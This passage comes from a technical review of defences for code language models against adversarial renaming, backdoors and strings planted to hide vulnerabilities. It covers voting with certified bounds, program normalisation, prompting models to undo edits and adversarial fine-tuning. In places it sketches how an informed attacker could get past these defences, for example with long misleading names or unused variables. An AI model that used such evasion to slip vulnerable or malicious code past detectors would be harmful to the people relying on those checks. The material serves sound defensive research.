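ENBECOME also did well on two tasks with more than two possible answers. On functionality classification, the attack success rate fell from 32.10% to 1.93% and accuracy stayed high, at 96.72%. On CodeChef, the rate fell from 81.53% to 17.12%, but clean accuracy dropped by 4.26%, the largest loss in these experiments. Some names in CodeChef programs apparently help CodeBERT predict the type of defect.

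Voting also gave partial protection against BadCode, which plants a backdoor during training. The backdoor's success rate fell from over 96% to 9.30% on clone detection, but only from 91.55% to 42.31% on defect detection.

### The number of copies and the share of edited names

Han and colleagues varied both settings on 1,000 defect-detection programs, again with ALERT's examples. The attack success rate was 47.0% without a defence, 8.8% with 100 copies, and 8.9% with 1,000 or 10,000. One hundred votes are evidently enough to find the majority in most cases. They did not test fewer than 100 copies, which might work equally well.

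The share of identifiers edited in each copy made little difference. The attack's success rate fell to 10.2% when 30% were edited, 9.4% when 60% were, and 9.1% when all were. If the defence worked mainly by removing the attacker's names, editing 30% should have been much less effective, because most copies would still contain them. ALERT's examples are probably fragile, as CodeDenoise's high detection rate also suggested, so almost any further change to the names restores the right answer.

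An attacker could avoid this fragility by continuing the search after the first success until the model is confident in its wrong answer. Against such an attacker, the 90% rate would matter much more than it did in this test.

### The certificate

The certificate bounds the effect of every possible set of names, whereas an attack looks for one set that changes the answer. Its basic argument comes from image classification. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) erase most of the pixels in each copy of an image, classify what is left, and take a majority vote.

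Suppose program x has h identifiers and each copy keeps k of them, chosen at random. Let p(x, y) be the share of all possible copies on which the model answers y. An attacker changes at most r identifiers and produces x′. The proof then goes as follows:

1. A copy keeps none of the attacker's r names with probability C(h − r, k) / C(h, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It keeps at least one with probability β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k).
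2. If a copy keeps none of the changed names, the copy of x and the copy of x′ are identical, so the model gives them the same answer.
3. The attacker can therefore remove votes for y only from copies that keep at least one changed name.
4. Han and colleagues conclude, in their first theorem, that p(x, y) − p(x′, y) ≤ β · p_high, where p_high is an upper bound on p(x, y).

The second theorem follows directly. If p_low is a lower bound on p(x, y) and

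p_low − β · p_high > 0.5

then y still has more than half the votes on x′, so the defended answer stays the same. The certified radius is the largest r that satisfies the inequality.

The two bounds are necessary because the model runs on only a sample of the possible copies. If n of N sampled copies vote for y, Han and colleagues set p_low and p_high to the α and 1 − α quantiles of a beta distribution with parameters n and N − n + 1. They set α to 0.001, so the guarantee holds with about 99.9% confidence.

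When all N copies agree, the lower bound is p_low = α^(1/N). For 100 votes out of 100 and α = 0.001, it is 0.001^(1/100), or 0.933. If the true share of votes were any lower, a unanimous result would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The upper bound is practically 1.

With seven identifiers and one left intact per copy, β is simply r/7, which gives the following values:

| Identifiers changed (r) | β | 0.933 − β | Certified? |
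|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.933 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.790 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.648 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.505 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.362 | No |

The certified radius is 3, by a narrow margin. Even a unanimous vote across 100 copies cannot certify more than about 43% of the names in a program. This share is smaller for longer programs. If a program has 20 identifiers and each copy keeps two, a unanimous vote certifies only four of them, because each copy has two chances to include a changed name.

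More copies strengthen the certificate even when they don't lower the attack success rate. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies raises the lower bound to 0.993, which increases the radius from 3 to 4 for a program with nine identifiers and one intact name per copy. A unanimous vote of ten copies gives a lower bound of 0.501 and certifies nothing.

Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 for defect detection, where programs have 6.55 identifiers on average, and 2.39 for clone detection, where they have 8.20. On average, the radius is 29% of a program's identifiers for defect detection and 31% for clone detection. In their comparison of models, they report a larger radius (1.85) but a smaller share (22%) for CodeBERT on defect detection, and I see no obvious way to reconcile the two sets of figures.

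Each certificate applies to a single program, so the averages don't show how well any particular program is protected. A program with a radius of zero has no guarantee. The averages may also be one too high. As Han and colleagues describe it, the algorithm raises r until the inequality fails and returns that r, but it guarantees the answer only for fewer than r changes. In the example above, it would return 4 although the guarantee covers only three names.

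Even taken at face value, the certificate covers only small attacks. MHM sometimes renames almost every variable in a program, and a certified radius of one or two names gives no guarantee against such attacks. The low attack success rates in the experiments and the certified radius are separate kinds of evidence, and neither supports the other.

### Gaps in the proof

The second step of the proof requires a copy to erase the names it does not keep. Levine and Feizi replace each dropped pixel with a "no information" symbol distinct from every colour. ENBECOME edits the characters of a name instead, so part of the name remains. If an attacker has renamed `size` to `buffer`, a copy of the original might contain `sqze` and a copy of the altered program `bufxer`. The model may answer these copies differently even though neither keeps the attacker's name intact.

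For example, suppose a classifier answers "vulnerable" whenever a program contains a name longer than 15 letters. A clean program with seven short names gets 100 votes out of 100 for "not vulnerable", and the formula gives it a radius of 3. An attacker then renames one variable to `temporaryconnectionbuffer`. Randomly changing a few characters in each copy leaves the name long, so all 100 copies vote "vulnerable". One renaming has changed the answer, even though the certificate was supposed to protect it against three.

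Real models are less crude, but a long name with one altered letter keeps most of its sub-words. One of Han and colleagues' own results fits the objection. If ENBECOME erased names completely when it edited every identifier, its copies of an original program and of ALERT's version would be identical, and ALERT's renaming could have no effect. Yet 9.1% of ALERT's examples still got a wrong answer. Some of these may be programs that the vote gets wrong even without an attack, so the figure alone doesn't prove that the erasure is incomplete.

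Han and colleagues first define k as the number of identifiers that a copy changes, but in their proof k is the number it keeps. The formula for β is correct only if k counts the identifiers kept. If k were 6, the number of changed names in the example, β would be 0.857 for a single renaming, and no program with seven identifiers would have a radius above zero.

The fourth step has a different problem. The attacker can remove votes only from copies that both answer y and keep a changed name. Han and colleagues bound the probability of both happening by multiplying the separate probabilities, which is valid only if the two events are independent or tend not to occur together. An attacker will choose names for which they tend to occur together.

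Suppose again that each copy keeps one of seven names. The model answers correctly if that name is one of five informative ones and wrongly if it is one of the other two. The true share of correct votes is 5/7, or 0.714. If the attacker replaces two of the five informative names with misleading ones, only 3/7 of the copies still vote correctly, and the correct answer loses its majority. But the formula gives 0.714 − 0.286 × 0.714 = 0.510, so with enough copies to measure the share precisely, it certifies the program against this attack.

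Levine and Feizi avoid the problem by subtracting the whole of β, as if every copy with a changed name had voted for y and then switched. In this example, their formula gives 0.714 − 0.286 = 0.429 and correctly does not certify two changes. The two formulas differ little when the vote is lopsided, and give practically the same result when it is unanimous. But with 78 votes out of 100 and seven identifiers, Han and colleagues' formula certifies one change (0.505) and Levine and Feizi's certifies none (0.488).

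The extra factor resembles one in RanMASK, a defence for text classifiers by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. RanMASK replaces words with a mask symbol, so the second step of the proof holds for it. Its factor is the probability that the model answers y given that the copy keeps at least one changed word. With that definition the theorem is correct, but the probability depends on which words the attacker changes.

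In practice, Zeng, Xu and colleagues replace the conditional probability with the overall share of votes for y, the same shortcut Han and colleagues use in their theorem. To justify it, they picked 200 random sets of words for each text, estimated the conditional probability over 10,000 masked copies, and found almost no difference from the overall share. However, an attacker doesn't pick words at random. In the example with five informative names, the average over random choices is exactly the overall share, 5/7, but the conditional probability is 1 when the attacker chooses two informative names.

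Even with a correct proof, the certificate would have two further limits. It covers the replacement of existing names, so it doesn't apply if the attacker adds an unused variable, as the dead-code version of DAMP does. It also describes the vote over all possible copies, whereas a user sees a vote over 100. If 50.5% of all possible copies vote for the right answer in a yes-or-no task, a vote of 100 copies will fail to give it a majority about half the time. Levine and Feizi point out this difference between the full and sampled votes, and let their classifier abstain when the vote is close.

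A developer could fix most of this by replacing the chosen identifiers with fixed placeholders such as `var_1` and subtracting the whole of β, but accuracy may fall. RanMASK and Levine and Feizi's method both train the classifier on partly erased inputs, whereas Han and colleagues present the lack of training as ENBECOME's main advantage. CodeBERT was pretrained on inputs with hidden words, but a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary code may do badly when nine names in ten are placeholders. Training on masked code would prepare the classifier for such inputs, but it would make ENBECOME a partly active defence.

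### An attack on the voting system

RanMASK's results are the closest available evidence on attacks that query the vote itself. The attacks change words or characters and use the defended classifier's output to guide their search. The table gives their success rates in per cent on a dataset of news articles, where RanMASK hides 90% of the words. "Averaged scores" means the defence adds up the model's scores for each answer over all the copies instead of counting votes.

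| Attack | No defence | RanMASK, averaged scores | RanMASK, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83.2 | 52.1 | 39.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8 | 66.1 | 53.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 65.0 | 45.4 | 36.0 |

Voting helps, but the attacks still succeed between a third and a half of the time, far more often than the roughly 10% that Han and colleagues report on defect detection, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. The gap between the last two columns is also informative, because both use the same underlying model and hide the same words. Zeng, Xu and colleagues explain that a majority vote can disrupt attacks that follow small changes in the model's score. A single changed word may lower the model's confidence on every copy without switching any votes, so the attacker learns nothing from the query. Part of the protection therefore comes from giving the attacker less information,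 and an attack that needs less information could get past it.

The defence was much weaker on short film reviews, where the answer often depends on one or two words. Hiding 90% of the words reduced accuracy to 49.6%, no better than guessing, so Zeng, Xu and colleagues hid only 30%. The three attacks then succeeded between 70.3% and 87.7% of the time with plain voting, and between 53.1% and 74.8% when a language model chose which words to hide. ENBECOME might need a similar compromise on code tasks that depend heavily on names, such as authorship attribution.

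The closest evidence for code comes from *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), which tested a weaker vote over five copies with at most two random renamings each. This vote lowered the success of optimised renaming attacks on three language models by only 1.6 to 8.9 points.

An attacker who knows how ENBECOME works could use long names made of several telling words, which would survive a few changed characters. They could also add many unused variables with similar misleading names, so that almost every copy keeps some of them intact. Or they could make structural edits, which pass through the vote unchanged. None of these attacks requires gradients, and nobody seems to have tried them against ENBECOME.

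Researchers may reuse old examples here because attacking the voting system directly is slow. Each query takes about two seconds, including the time to make the copies, so ALERT's 1,080 or so queries would take about 37 minutes per program, or nearly 26 days for 1,000 programs. But a malware author who needs to get only one file past a classifier can easily wait 37 minutes.

### The price of a hundred copies

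ENBECOME needs no training, but it repeats its work for every program. Han and colleagues timed ENBECOME, SPACE and RoPGen on 1,000 clean programs, measuring preparation separately from inference, the time the model takes to answer. Preparation for SPACE and RoPGen is one-time extra training. ENBECOME instead has to make altered copies of the 1,000 test programs, which took 1,328 seconds on defect detection and 1,365 on clone detection.

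That comparison overstates ENBECOME's advantage. Han and colleagues report that it saves about 38 and 95 hours over RoPGen, but they compare RoPGen's whole training time with the time ENBECOME needs to make copies of only 1,000 programs. A deployed system has to make new copies for every new program, so the table counts copying time as part of the time per query.

| Task | Defence | Training, once | Making copies, per program | Running the model, per program | Total per program |
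|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | SPACE | 2,240 s | – | 0.015 s | 0.015 s |
| Defects | RoPGen | 141,010 s | – | 0.010 s | 0.010 s |
| Defects | ENBECOME | – | 1.328 s | 0.724 s | 2.052 s |
| Clones | SPACE | 10,268 s | – | 0.016 s | 0.016 s |
| Clones | RoPGen | 342,545 s | – | 0.014 s | 0.014 s |
| Clones | ENBECOME | – | 1.365 s | 1.535 s | 2.900 s |

The break-even point, the number of programs after which training has saved as much time as it took, is the training time divided by the time saved per program. For SPACE on defect detection, that is 2,240 / (2.052 − 0.015), or about 1,100 programs. For RoPGen it is 141,010 / (2.052 − 0.010), or about 69,000. On clone detection, the break-even points are about 3,600 programs for SPACE and 119,000 for RoPGen.

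A service that checks 10,000 functions a day would therefore make up for the computation used to train with SPACE within three hours, and with RoPGen in a week. ENBECOME requires the least total computation only when a model is used occasionally or replaced often, since SPACE and RoPGen require training for each new model.

These figures depend on how efficiently the copies are made. Editing names is simple text processing that a developer could speed up by running it on several processors. If making copies took no time, the break-even points on defect detection would rise to about 3,200 programs for SPACE and 197,000 for RoPGen. Running the model would still take about 50 times as long as with SPACE, because every answer requires 100 passes.

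ENBECOME needs only the model's answers, so a company that rents a model through an API could use it, but the company would pay for 100 calls per program. That is cheap for a small classifier like CodeBERT. For a large language model that charges by input length, it could make the defence too expensive for routine use. Using fewer copies would reduce the bill and might still stop many attacks, but the certificate would shrink quickly. With 20 copies and seven identifiers, even a unanimous vote certifies only one name.

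## Normalising code and prompting the model to undo changes

Normalisation rewrites every program into one standard form before the model receives it, so many altered versions of a program become the same input. ENBECOME counters misleading names by taking a vote over 100 runs of the model, whereas a normaliser removes them in one pass. A large language model can attempt the same clean-up if its prompt describes the changes to undo. Both methods protect against the edits described in the rules or the prompt, and both can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary code.

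### One standard form for many programs

Take a three-line function in C:

```c
int area(int width, int height) {
    return width * height;
}
```

A simple normaliser might delete comments, number the names in order of appearance, and delete any block whose condition is a constant that is false. It turns the function into this:

```c
int FUNC0(int VAR0, int VAR1) {
    return VAR0 * VAR1;
}
```

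The table shows what happens when an attacker edits the function first.

| Attacker's edit | Result after normalisation |
|---|---|
| Rename `width` to `buffer` | Same standard form |
| Add a misleading comment | Same standard form |
| Add `if (1 == 2) { log(); }` | Same standard form |
| Add `if ((width * width + width) % 2 == 1) { log(); }` | The block stays |
| Add the unused variable `int q = 0;` | An extra line with `VAR2` |
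| Write `height * width` | `VAR1 * VAR0` |

The block in the fourth row never runs, because width² + width equals width × (width + 1), and the product of two consecutive integers is always even. A tool that evaluates only constants can't detect this. A developer could add a rule for this formula, but an attacker could use a different formula. The other two gaps are easier to close with rules that delete unused variables and sort the operands of a multiplication. If the tool didn't delete unused variables, one near the top of a longer function would also shift the number of every later name.

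### The guarantee and its price

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) shows when normalisation guarantees robustness. Its method, normalise-and-predict, trains a classifier f on standard forms N(x) and answers each query with f(N(x)). The analysis puts two programs in the same group if a chain of allowed edits, each taken in either direction, connects them. A classifier resists every sequence of allowed edits exactly when it gives the same answer throughout each group. If N maps all programs in a group to the same member, f(N(x)) meets this condition for any f, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

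The best accuracy that such a system can reach is

Σ over groups C of [ max over answers l of Σ over x in C of μ(x) · P(l | x) ]

where μ(x) is how often program x occurs and P(l | x) is the probability that l is its correct answer. Suppose two programmers write identical programs, except that Ann, who wrote 60% of them, uses `for` loops and Ben uses `while` loops. A classifier that looks at the loops is right every time, until an attacker swaps the loops and makes it wrong every time. Normalising the loops puts both programmers in one group, so the best remaining strategy is always to answer "Ann", which is right 60% of the time with or without an attack.

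In this example, adversarial training has the same best possible accuracy under attack as normalisation. Wang and colleagues prove that this is true whenever the allowed edits can be reversed, as semantics-preserving changes normally can.

Finding an exact standard form can take exponential time, so Wang and colleagues built a faster approximation called FastNorm. It counts 16 features of a program, such as `for` loops and C-style input and output calls, and applies only rewrites that lower the total. A program with three `for` loops, two `printf` calls and none of the other features therefore needs at most five rewrites. Two versions of the same program sometimes still end up with different forms.

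The FastNorm tests used an authorship attribution task with 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers, and the same tree-search attack as RoPGen's tests. FastNorm covers 35 of the attack's 42 kinds of rewrite. The table gives a recurrent network's accuracy in per cent. In the last row, the attacker starts from the standard form and uses only the seven kinds of rewrite that FastNorm does not cover.

| Test programs | No defence | Adversarial training | Normalise-and-predict |
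|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.4 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Attack with the 35 covered rewrites | 21.1 | 30.8 | 73.7 |
| Attack with all 42 rewrites | 0.9 | 25.1 | 71.5 |
| Attack with the seven ignored rewrites | 21.1 | 26.2 | 49.9 |

Normalisation lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Compared with the undefended network under the 42-rewrite attack, that loss is worth accepting if attackers send more than about 12% of the programs, or about 17% if they know to use the rewrites that FastNorm ignores. The 49.9% accuracy is the more realistic figure for an informed attacker. An attack with all 42 rewrites did less damage than one with only seven, probably because it used much of its search on edits that FastNorm undoes.

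Adversarial training came out badly in the comparison. The attack is so slow that Wang and colleagues weakened it for training, cutting the search depth from 25 to five. Even with the weaker attack, adversarial training took more than 20 days, while normalising the data took less than 12 hours. The retrained network reached about 60% against the weaker attack but only 25.1% against the full one.

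Normalisation rules that suit one task can make a model less accurate on another. FastNorm replaces every shorter integer type with `long long`, which matters little for identifying who wrote the code. In vulnerability detection, the same rule could remove an integer overflow that the model should find.

### Replacing the names

Wang and colleagues left variable and function names alone because changing them could obscure who wrote the code. However, attacks most often target names. *CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 attacks on pretrained code models, 13 of which rename variables. Replacing every name blocks all such renaming, but it lowered code2vec's scores.

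In the master's thesis *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Gonçalves (2025) tested name replacement together with adversarial fine-tuning. The thesis presents SCoPE2, a tool that can either alter programs for training or standardise them. The model was a 1.23-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2 already trained to detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions with generic names.

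Gonçalves split 10,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. SCoPE2 altered the functions by inserting dead code, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, swapping comparisons, rewriting constants, and replacing function names and half of the variable names. After fine-tuning the model on the altered functions, Gonçalves added a layer that replaces all remaining names when someone uses the model. The table gives scores in per cent.

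| Model | Test functions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean, generic names | 66 | 65 | 67 | 66 |
| Original | Altered | 60 | 62 | 60 | 59 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | Altered | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned, with normalisation | Altered, generic names | 64 | 66 | 64 | 63 |

Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss, and the extra layer slightly lowered the score. With only 1,000 test functions, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The test also left little for the layer to correct, because no test program contained a name chosen to mislead. SCoPE2 replaces names with neutral ones like `VAR0`, which the original model had already seen in training. The layer might have helped a great deal against an attack like ALERT.

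The thesis doesn't test the original model with normalisation alone, which would have separated the effect of the passive defence from that of retraining. It also doesn't report how well the fine-tuned model does on clean code. The altered functions were made with fixed rules, not by searching for the most harmful version, yet the most heavily altered ones still changed up to 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers. Dead code is one reason to expect such failures, since SCoPE2 has a rule for inserting it but none for deleting it.

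Replacing names takes very little time. SCoPE2 replaced the names and removed the comments in 1,000 functions in six seconds on four processor cores, compared with 3 minutes 42 seconds for the older version of the tool. SCoPE2 therefore takes about six milliseconds per function, while ENBECOME takes more than a second just to make its copies.

### Retraining on standard forms

CoDefense normalises the training data and each input, so it is both an active and a passive defence. The model therefore learns from the same standard forms it receives after deployment. Training this way also helped code2vec when names were hidden from it.

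Tian, Kuang and colleagues tested CoDefense in 27 settings, combining three attacks, three models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) and three tasks (clone detection, vulnerability detection and comment generation). CoDefense stopped 95.33% of the attacks on average and took 85.86% less time than adversarial training. The time saving makes sense because tianzhaotju's *CoDefense* repository holds a separate adversarial training set for each combination of task, model and attack, whereas normalisation needs only one new training set per task.

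Tian and colleagues chose ALERT and WIR-Random as the strongest renaming attacks that need only a model's outputs. Their third attack, StyleTransfer, inserts dead code and restructures programs without renaming anything. Two thirds of the settings therefore involve only renaming, which is the easiest change to normalise away. However, CoDefense must still have averaged at least about 86% against StyleTransfer to reach 95.33% overall, even if it stopped every renaming attack, assuming that all settings count equally.

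These results probably come from old adversarial examples, because the repository's commands test the retrained models on saved files of programs and don't rerun the attacks with the normaliser in place. An attacker who reran them could keep only the edits that survive normalisation, like the odd-looking condition in the `area` function.

*UNICODE* (2025) presents UniCode, which tries to restore the information lost when names are removed. It replaces all names with placeholders, has a large language model write meaningful new ones, and fine-tunes the code model on the result. EP-Shield's repair model works from a program that still contains the attacker's names, which could influence its suggestions. UniCode's language model receives the program with placeholders instead, so an attacker cannot steer it by renaming alone.

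UniCode was the best defence in 82.22% of the cases tested, compared with defences including CodeDenoise and MARVEL. Its average improvement over them ranged from 9.86% to 46.1%. But the new names are guesses based on the code's structure, so they can't restore meaning that only the old names conveyed. UniCode also needs a call to a language model for every input, which makes it much slower than replacing names by rule.

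### Asking the model to undo the changes

A company that rents a language model can't retrain it on code in a standard form, but it can change the prompt. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* tested this on models from 2023, which newer ones have since overtaken. The attack inserted print statements and dead code, renamed variables and replaced constants at up to five places in a Python function. The edits were selected to fool a small network with 48 million parameters, and the researchers then gave the altered functions to the large models. Each model had to choose the function's name from a list of 500.

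The researchers tried three kinds of prompt:

- Examples of altered functions with their correct names.
- A handwritten instruction to remove the false `if` statement and the print statement before answering.
- An instruction that GPT-4 wrote after seeing original and altered code and a description of the possible changes. It covers print statements, dead code, constants and names, and tells the model to preserve the code's logic.

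The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Clean lost" is the share of unaltered functions that the model named correctly without the defence and incorrectly with it.

| Model | No defence | Examples | Clean lost | Handwritten instruction | Clean lost | GPT-4's instruction | Clean lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.49 | 30.15 | 6.43 | 24.71 | 7.41 | 6.07 | 5.70 |
| GPT-4 | 21.04 | 14.63 | 8.06 | 16.57 | 8.21 | 3.86 | 5.04 |
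| Claude-Instant-1 | 25.11 | 9.70 | 9.49 | 19.20 | 20.25 | – | – |
| Claude-2 | 22.99 | 10.91 | 13.42 | 20.97 | 17.62 | – | – |

The instruction that GPT-4 wrote worked best by far. With it, GPT-4 made slightly fewer mistakes on altered functions than on clean ones, so most of the remaining errors probably come from changing the prompt and not from the attack. When GPT-4 wrote the instruction from examples alone, without the description of the changes, the attack success rates were 10.48% on GPT-3.5 and 4.30% on GPT-4. Including the description helped GPT-3.5 noticeably but made little difference to GPT-4.

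For Claude-2, the handwritten instruction prevented about two successful attacks per hundred functions but spoiled nearly 18 correct answers per hundred clean functions. Prompting with examples worked better, but it would reduce Claude-2's total errors only if attackers sent more than half of the functions. For GPT-4 with its own instruction, the threshold is about 23%. Both thresholds are somewhat too high because the test counted clean answers that the prompt spoiled but not any that it corrected.

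The researchers also let the models answer "I don't know". GPT-3.5 then declined to name 83.20% of the altered functions, but also 27.8% of the clean ones, and its accuracy on clean functions fell from 60.7% to 40.6%. GPT-4 never declined. The option was therefore not a reliable way to detect attacks.

Asking the model for the original code in a separate step makes its errors visible. In one example, GPT-3.5 removed the inserted branches but left the meaningless assignment `traverse = 1`, while GPT-4 removed all the inserted code. An instruction to restore variable names has a more basic limit, because the original names are no longer in the program and the model has to invent plausible ones.

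### Newer models and restructured code

The edits in that test were mostly insertions, which language models are good at removing. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Qwen2.5, on a wider range of changes. The models had to normalise code containing a backdoor trigger, and they removed almost all inserted triggers. When the triggers were equivalent rewrites of existing code, the most effective model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, disrupted only 48.17% of them, and larger models did worse.

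This test used backdoors rather than adversarial examples, but undoing the edit is the same task in both cases. A rewritten loop is harder to spot than an inserted print statement because it is ordinary, working code. A rule-based tool doesn't have to spot it, since it can convert every `for` loop to a `while` loop. For known structural edits, a fixed normaliser may therefore be more dependable than a prompt and need much less compute. Stronger models released since this test may do better.

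Yang, He and colleagues report in *HogVul* that changing either the names or the syntax in a program can still hide critical flaws from vulnerability detectors based on language models. They argue that earlier attacks explored too few altered programs because they used each kind of edit separately. If a defence normalises only names, like the layer in SCoPE2, an attacker who combines the two could still change the syntax.

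## Defences tested against new attacks on code language models

Two studies from 2026 retrained code models on adversarial examples and then searched for new attacks on the retrained models. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* retrained a language model that looks for security bugs, and *Vulnerable Code Search* retrained a model that ranks code snippets against a query. The retrained bug detector resisted some kinds of edit much better but was about twice as easy to fool by renaming. The search model either stayed nearly as easy to fool or lost half its ability to find the right snippet. The first study also tested two passive defences, one of which works against any attacker but protects only part of the program.

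### The attack and the detectors

In the detector study, researchers collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public datasets and asked six language models to classify them as vulnerable or benign. Whenever a model correctly answered "vulnerable", they tried to change its answer to "benign" by inserting a short string where it would not affect how the program runs. The five places they used were an identifier, a comment, the name of an unused macro, a block disabled by a preprocessor directive, and a branch that never runs. They chose each string with a search guided by the model's gradients on ten functions, then reused it on all the others.

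The study reports complete resistance as well as attack success rates. Complete resistance is the share of the vulnerabilities a model found before the attack that it still finds under all five versions of the attack. With strings optimised on the model itself, complete resistance was 0.13% for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12% for CodeAstra and 9.61% for StarCoder2.

These detectors were weak even without an attacker. Llama found 31.04% of the vulnerable functions and raised a false alarm on 16.8% of 500 harmless ones. CodeAstra, a model built for vulnerability detection, flagged 69.08% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than guessing. StarCoder2 flagged 99.04% of the vulnerable functions, so it probably flags almost any function. Llama's results are therefore the most informative, but they may not apply to a detector that works well.

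### Removing comments and preprocessor directives

The simplest defence deletes all comments and preprocessor directives before the model reads the code. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for strings that the researchers optimised on another model with 14 billion parameters. The defence reduced all nine rates to zero. The last two columns show how the defence changed the model's answers on unattacked code.

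| Model | Comment | Switched-off block | Macro | Vulnerabilities found, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 91.53 | 98.84 | 85.81 | 1,121 → 1,179 | 11.0% → 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.50 | 99.03 | 96.33 | 1,552 → 1,685 | 16.8% → 18.0% |
| CodeAstra | 78.60 | 42.59 | 75.48 | 3,454 → 3,457 | 70.0% → 63.4% |

No new attack is needed to confirm the zeros, because the clean-up works as an exact normaliser for these three places.

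The study counts the changed answers on clean code as a drawback, because they show that the models were relying on text the compiler ignores. In this test, though, the changes mostly helped the defender. Qwen found 58 more vulnerabilities and raised fewer false alarms, while Llama found 133 more but raised six more false alarms among the 500 harmless functions. A bigger worry is that the clean-up could remove real bugs before the code reaches the model. To reach zero for switched-off blocks, it presumably deletes the code inside them as well as the directives around them, and real C projects use the same directives to choose code for a particular operating system or build.

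The clean-up leaves strings in identifiers and dead branches unchanged. On Llama, strings optimised on the model itself succeeded 43.49% of the time as identifiers and 86.66% of the time in dead branches, so an attacker who knows about the clean-up would use those places. The study did not test a fuller normaliser that also replaces names and deletes dead branches.

### A vote over five copies

The second passive defence is the weaker vote already compared with ENBECOME. It votes over five copies of the code, each with up to two identifiers renamed to random valid names. The researchers tested it against strings planted as identifiers. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

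| Model | No defence | Vote over five copies | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 43.49 | 34.57 | −8.9 |
| CodeAstra | 85.41 | 82.71 | −2.7 |
| StarCoder2 | 16.27 | 14.63 | −1.6 |

The study concludes that optimised names are robust to small random changes. The design of the vote suggests a simpler explanation, which is that most copies still contain the attacker's name. Take a function with ten identifiers, one of which the attacker chose. If a copy renames two at random, it removes the planted name with a probability of 20%. The vote is sure to be free of the name's influence only if at least three of the five copies have lost it, and the probability of that is

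10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. For longer functions it is lower still. The test therefore says little about heavier smoothing, such as the method of Han and colleagues, which changes about nine names in ten in each of 100 copies.

The vote looks weak even under favourable test conditions. The researchers optimised the strings on each model without the vote, so the attacker was unaware of the defence. The success rates without the defence also depend on which ten functions the search used. Over three such sets, the rate on Llama averaged 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so the 43.49% in the table comes from one of the more successful runs.

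### Fine-tuning Llama on planted strings

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code language models, describes adversarial training as the main emerging defence against edits that preserve a program's behaviour. It also warns that badly balanced training data can make the model worse on ordinary code or fail to protect it against new attack strategies. Both problems occurred in the detector study's adversarial training of Llama.

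The researchers used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to the model's weights. The training data contained:

- vulnerable functions without any attack, labelled "vulnerable"
- copies of vulnerable functions with a planted string, covering all five places, also labelled "vulnerable"
- 500 harmless functions, labelled "benign"

After three passes over this data, they repeated the search on the hardened model to find new strings, then tested these strings on functions the model had not seen in training. Figures are in per cent.

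| Place of the string | Success before | Success after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 43.49 | 89.56 | +46.1 |
| Comment | 42.01 | 0.16 | −41.9 |
| Switched-off block | 99.03 | 0.00 | −99.0 |
| Macro | 65.46 | 16.91 | −48.6 |
| Dead branch | 86.66 | 68.20 | −18.5 |
| At least one of the five | 99.87 | 96.12 | −3.8 |
| Vulnerabilities found without an attack | 31.04 | 24.72 | −6.3 |

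After hardening, strings in comments and switched-off blocks almost stopped working, but renaming worked twice as often. This 46-point rise is about four times the standard deviation between search runs on the original model, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers hardened only one model once. An attacker who can try all five places still gets 96.12% of the detected vulnerabilities past the hardened model.

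On clean code, the hardened model's recall, the share of vulnerable functions it finds, is about a fifth lower than the original's. Out of 1,000 vulnerable functions, the original model finds about 310 and the hardened model about 247. If an attacker tries every place, fewer than one of the original model's detections survives, compared with about ten of the hardened model's.

The study explains the loss as an over-correction towards the answer "vulnerable". That doesn't fit, since a model that leans towards "vulnerable" would find more of the vulnerable functions. The training data suggests another explanation. Every function with a planted string was vulnerable and no harmless function had one, so the model could lower its training loss by treating a strange string as a sign of a bug. That would make it resistant to strings in comments, but it could also make vulnerable functions without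 strange strings look safer. If this is right, the hardened model should raise false alarms on harmless functions with odd comments, which would be easy to check. It would not explain why renaming became more effective. The study suggests that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to variable names.

The fine-tuning also adds little to the clean-up described above. Deleting comments and directives already covers the three places where it helped most, completely and without training. Of the other two places, dead branches became somewhat safer and identifiers much less safe. The researchers recommend combining defences, but this pair overlaps so much that a developer who already cleans the input might do better not to fine-tune Llama.

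This test of new attacks has two limits. The new strings went into the same five places that the training data covered, so the results don't show how the model would handle a string somewhere else. On the original Llama, the success rate of an optimised comment ranged from 22.87% to 74.94% depending on where in the function it stood. Each string also had to work on many functions at once, which is harder for an attacker than optimising a string for one particular function.

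### The cost on clean code in other studies

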